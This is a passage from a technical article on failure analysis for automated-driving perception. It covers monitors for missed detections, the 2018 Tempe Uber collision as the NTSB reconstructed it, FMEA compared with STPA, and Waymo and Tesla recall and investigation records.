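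They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, not imperfect training. A longer report from the same project, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), limits the claim to trains at up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure rates for faster ones. It suggests adding radar and lidar to reduce the risk further. These sensors would also remove some of the causes of error that cameras share.

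### Can a monitor notice a missed object?

*TRIM* (2026) calls a missed object a "silent" failure because the planning software gets no indication that anything is missing. But other evidence of the object may exist, such as a radar echo, a detection a moment earlier, or activity inside the network. In the many misses that Miller and colleagues traced to the classifier, the network may have picked up features of the object before discarding it.

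Several recent monitors use a second network that learns which patterns of activity in the detector tend to accompany misses, leaving the detector unchanged. *LFA* (2026), a monitor for camera detectors, counts an image as an error if even one labelled object has no matching box. Earlier monitors learned to predict the average precision for the whole image, which can stay high when the detector misses one object among many.

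For braking decisions, the stricter label is too broad because it treats a missed car at the far end of a car park like a missed pedestrian in the lane. If an image contains 20 objects and the detector misses each with a probability of 5%, it misses at least one in 64% of such images, so even a perfect monitor would raise an alarm most of the time. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) narrows the target by training a monitor to predict whether the detector has missed a person. This target matches the hazard better, though it still includes missed people on distant pavements.

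*TRIM* applies the idea to lidar. It condenses the detector's internal activity into a few statistics per frame and tracks them over time to detect current and imminent misses. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it distinguished frames with misses from those without better than an otherwise identical monitor that used only one frame. This is plausible because the conditions that cause misses usually last longer than one frame.

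A monitor can therefore catch some missed objects even without a second sensor. For the FMEA, the team needs to know not only that separation improves but also what share of missed pedestrians in the car's path the monitor catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The team also has to consider that a monitor using the same image as the detector can't find a pedestrian whom glare has erased from it, and that the monitor may not recognise kinds of miss absent from the labelled data it learned from.

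### What the car can do after an alarm

In the railway study, an alarm stops the train. This is reasonable for a freight train because the signalling system keeps other trains out of its section of track, but a car on a motorway has no such protection from the traffic behind it. The response must also be practical given the number of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of frames at ten frames per second, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, and the car can't brake hard for each one.

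Even gentle braking can help a great deal. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and the detector doesn't detect the person until the car is 10 metres away. If the car then immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it still hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If a monitor instead raises an alarm at 40 metres and the car starts braking at only 2 m/s², it has slowed to 31 km/h by the time the detector detects the person. Braking at 8 m/s² from there stops the car about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If the alarm is found to be false after one second, the car has slowed by about 7 km/h.

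Handing control to the driver takes longer. If the driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels 69 metres at 50 km/h, well past the pedestrian in this example. A takeover request suits lasting conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, if the car slows down in the meantime. Salvi and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms would lead to frequent requests. A driverless car has to find a safe place to stop instead, and its perception must still work well enough to get it there.

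## The 2018 Tempe collision and later recalls as FMEA rows

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's record of how its software detected and classified her.

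### The last six seconds

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, on a dry road lit by street lamps.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
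| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and waits |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

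The car did lose a little speed before the impact, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again.

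At a normal walking pace, Herzberg would have moved about 8 metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds. Her earlier positions would have shown this movement if the software had kept them each time it changed her label. Instead, it treated her as a new object after each change, either standing still or travelling along the adjacent lane.

Even if the software had consistently given the pedestrian the same wrong label, that might not have been enough to save her. When the label stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles.

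The NTSB gives two accounts of why the software never labelled the victim a pedestrian. The first is that there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. The second is that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The second account would explain a wrong predicted path, but not a wrong label. The bicycle may have changed her outline enough to confuse the classifier, but the investigation did not test this.

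### The second without braking

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

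The car braked if it could still avoid the crash within those two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and it never braked hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber told NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking, since 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

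The NTSB's speed figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 69.5 km/h.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| Actual events | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h |
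| 7 m/s² immediately | 28 km/h |

The delay made the outcome worse, but removing it alone would have changed little. The alert would have sounded a second earlier, but the software still would not have braked hard for a crash it could not avoid. With both the delay and that rule removed, the jerk limit, which capped how quickly braking could build up, would have left the impact speed at about 56 km/h. After the collision, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

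Uber reported that these changes had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its report is weak evidence about faster roads.

Earlier recognition would have helped far more. Uber simulated the collision with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. A car travelling at 72 km/h can stop within that distance by braking at only about 2.3 m/s². However, Uber ran the simulation itself, on a collision that its developers had already studied.

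The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the maximum speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

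### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked afterwards.

Police later placed an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle at the same spot and time of night. A second officer, driving slowly towards her, could see her from 194 metres. The second officer knew what to look for, so a driver who wasn't expecting her would probably have had to be closer to see her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

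The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation.

### Four rows for one collision

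An FMEA team that recorded the collision as "missed pedestrian" would look for the wrong remedies. The usual operation-time measure for a missed object is a second sensor, but two sensors had detected Herzberg, first the radar and then the lidar 0.4 seconds later. The car had a position for her during most of the 5.6 seconds before impact.

The events fit better into four rows:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Effect | Measure |
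|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label that keeps changing | Classifier can't settle on a label for a person pushing a bicycle | Not established | Software ignores her earlier positions | Missing; Uber later kept positions when labels changed |
| Wrong predicted path | Software gives pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Omission in the design | Car does not slow down for her | Missing; Uber later added this goal |
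| No emergency braking | Software waits one second and does not brake hard for an unavoidable crash | Concern about false alarms | Car hits her at 63 km/h | Volvo's emergency braking, which was off |
| Operator does not brake | Attention fades during long supervision | One operator instead of two; few checks | Last safeguard is lost | Cabin camera, whose recordings supervisors rarely watched |

The word "insufficiency" properly fits only the first row, which describes a weakness in a trained classifier. The second and third rows describe software that did what its designers intended, and the fourth concerns a person.

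Ranking individual confusions does not fully capture the failure in the first row. Classification FMEA can rate the danger of mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist, but the system's switching between labels did additional harm. A team would need an entry for the sequence of errors as well as for each wrong label.

The omission in the second row was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators for these encounters, although the car's software did not fully cover them.

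### One failure at a time

An FMEA team normally examines each failure on the assumption that everything else works as intended, which makes each of the four rows look less dangerous than it was. If the labels keep changing, an attentive operator can brake. If the operator looks away for a moment, the software should brake. If the software waits for a second, an operator who has been watching the road can act during that time.

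The braking delay relied directly on the operator, whose inattention is the failure in the fourth row. The team therefore can't give the operator full credit as a control in the third row.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the operator's attention matters. Suppose the software fails to respond in time to one crossing pedestrian in 10,000. If the operator fails to step in for one of every 100 such cases, the car hits one pedestrian in a million. If the operator is looking down 34% of the time, as in Tempe, and always misses the pedestrian while doing so, the car hits about one in 29,000.

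The two failures are also not independent. The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which develops when a system works well for long periods. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Improving the software can therefore reduce the operator's attention, which the software depends on as a safeguard, and two separate FMEA rows would not show this connection.

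Fault trees handle combinations better than FMEA does. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the Tempe collision, including a fault tree but not an FMEA. The tree contains only AND gates because it describes an event that has already happened. It shows that the collision required Herzberg to cross where she did, emergency braking not to act, and the operator to intervene too late. But someone has to identify the branches first, and Stanton was working before the NTSB published its final report, so some of his details are wrong, such as the statement that the road had no lighting.

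### The same events in STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with control instead of failures. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases the method on a model in which accidents can have causes other than component failure. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent and draw a control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. They then look for unsafe control actions and work out how each could occur, following the sequence in Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020).

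Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. Applied to braking by Uber's software, they give:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Required action not given | Car keeps its speed as a person crosses into its path |
| Unsafe action given | Car brakes hard for a phantom with traffic close behind |
| Given too early or too late | Car starts braking only after the one-second delay |
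| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Car stops braking when the label changes |

The first two entries show the conflict behind the delay. An FMEA organised by error class could list the delay as a useful measure in the false-positive row without recording its effect on real pedestrians. The STPA table puts both hazards under the same control action, so an engineer who adds a delay to prevent the second is prompted to check the first and third.

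The next step is to explain each unsafe action. Thomas argues that accidents often happen because a controller's process model, its picture of the process it controls, is wrong. The software modeled an object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. The operator had not looked at the road recently, and the alert came too late to correct the operator's picture of it. Uber's managers relied on operators to watch the road, but rarely used the camera that could have shown them that operators were not watching. STPA includes the software, the operator and the managers as controllers in one diagram.

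Stanton used STAMP-CAST, a related method for analysing accidents, and found failures of control at every level, from the car's software to national regulation. But three human factors experts rated the method as complex, slow to apply and hard to use, and Stanton recommended a simpler diagram called AcciMap for road collisions.

### What FMEA leaves out, and how its users reply

Advocates of STPA object that FMEA examines one failure at a time and that it can miss causes other than component failure. An MIT thesis, *System theoretic process analysis of electric power steering for automotive applications*, lists design errors, flawed requirements, human factors and interactions between working components as areas where FMEA is limited. Thomas also argues in his thesis that some accidents happen even though every component operates exactly as designed. The Tempe collision supports this criticism,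 since the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The argument also applies to organisations. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) notes that few causes of the Texas City refinery explosion involved random equipment failures, and even those mostly reflected poor maintenance procedures. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about the safety culture at Uber, whose self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for safety.

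Leveson adds that STPA found more causal scenarios than the older methods in controlled studies. This matters if a team is worried about missing something, but a longer list doesn't by itself prevent more accidents. The team still has to decide which scenarios to address, and STPA provides no occurrence ratings to help them choose.

People who work with FMEA usually reply that the methods complement each other. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* credits FMEA and fault trees with reducing losses from component failures and presents STPA as an extension for hazards that arise without a component failure. Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared the four methods on an automatic emergency braking system and discussed combining them. The comparison judged the methods using a model of how people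 accept and use technology, rather than by which method finds the most hazards. Mallya (2015) mapped the results of STPA onto the early stages of ISO 26262, so a carmaker could use STPA without abandoning its existing process.

FMEA can also cover failures other than broken parts. If a team defines the function as "brake for anyone about to enter the lane", the standard failure modes include braking too late, not braking at all, and braking when the vehicle should not. The supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response covers what the vehicle does after a fault. All four Tempe rows fit in an ordinary FMEA table.

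But those rows and the STPA table were both written after the collision, when everyone knew what to look for, so the Tempe case can't show which method would have led Uber's engineers to question the delay in 2017. STPA does lead to that question more directly, because it examines braking as a whole. An FMEA team can also reach it by adding a row for every countermeasure and asking what that countermeasure does when the alarm is real.

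### Waymo's recalls over objects in the road

Much less public information is available about later cases. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has recalled its software several times because of how its cars responded to things in the road. The recall form that manufacturers submit to NHTSA has fields for the defect, the risk, the cause and any warning that drivers might notice.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, Waymo described the defect behind its 2024 recall as insufficient ability to avoid poles and similar permanent objects in the drivable area. The report lists the cause as "NR" (not reported). The recall applies to software from before 29 May 2024 and maps from before 4 June 2024, so Waymo updated both.

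An engineer can't turn this into a complete FMEA row. The detector may have missed the poles, or the software may have detected them and misjudged the danger. The map update may have addressed map data that contributed to the problem, or it may have been an extra safeguard. Each possibility calls for a different design-time measure.

For the 2025 recall over gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* again has "NR" for both the cause and the warning. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, the recall covered 1,212 cars, and Waymo knew of 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused an injury. The affected software predates a release of 7 November 2024, and Waymo said the recall did not affect any cars then on the road. InsideEVs reported that a separate NHTSA investigation of Waymo's driving system was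 still open when the recall became public in May 2025.

To turn the 16 collisions into an occurrence rate, an engineer would need to know how often the cars approached a gate or chain. Thin chains are probably harder to detect than solid gates, so the two should have separate rates.

Waymo described the errors in its more recent recalls more precisely:

| Subject of the recall | Stated behaviour | Had the car recognised the problem? |
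|---|---|---|
| School buses (December 2025) | Car stops or starts to stop, then drives on too early | At first |
| Flooded lanes (May 2026) | Car slows but may not stop on faster roads | Yes |
| Motorway construction zones (June 2026) | Car may enter and drive at speed | Not always |

In the flooded-lane recall, as in the Tempe collision, detection alone did not produce a safe response. Detecting more floods would not correct this failure, because Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars may fail to stop after detecting water that they might not be able to cross.

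As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. All affected cars had this update by 20 April 2026. In FMEA terms, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA replied to the recall report with the note "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended version.

The school-bus recall may involve another measure that, like Uber's braking delay, addressed one hazard and created another. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes the defect and then mentions features that keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles. One of these features may have made the cars move off.

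Waymo gives two explanations for failures in construction zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The car may give too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" fail to recognise the zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, so an FMEA needs a row for each. NHTSA's later version of the form, which Waymo submitted on 2 July 2026, has the same "and/or" wording.

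### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software concerns an operation-time measure. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars.

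In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) describes the problem as a failure of the software's degradation detection, which should detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver. The summary lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. None of the nine was reported through a complaint to NHTSA, whereas the agency received many complaints about phantom braking.

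The stated problem fits an FMEA row fairly well. Glare, fog and dust are the triggering conditions, the error is a missing or inadequate warning, and the effect is that the driver does not know to take over. The row relies on the same assumption Uber made in Tempe, that a person can still prevent the collision, so the warning's timing matters as much as whether it appears. The alert in Uber's car sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to be useful.

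NHTSA's opening summary gives no technical cause or remedy, which is normal for an ongoing investigation. It also doesn't include enough data to calculate the monitor's diagnostic coverage. NHTSA would need to know how often Tesla's cameras lost a usable view and in what share of those cases the driver was warned in time to brake.
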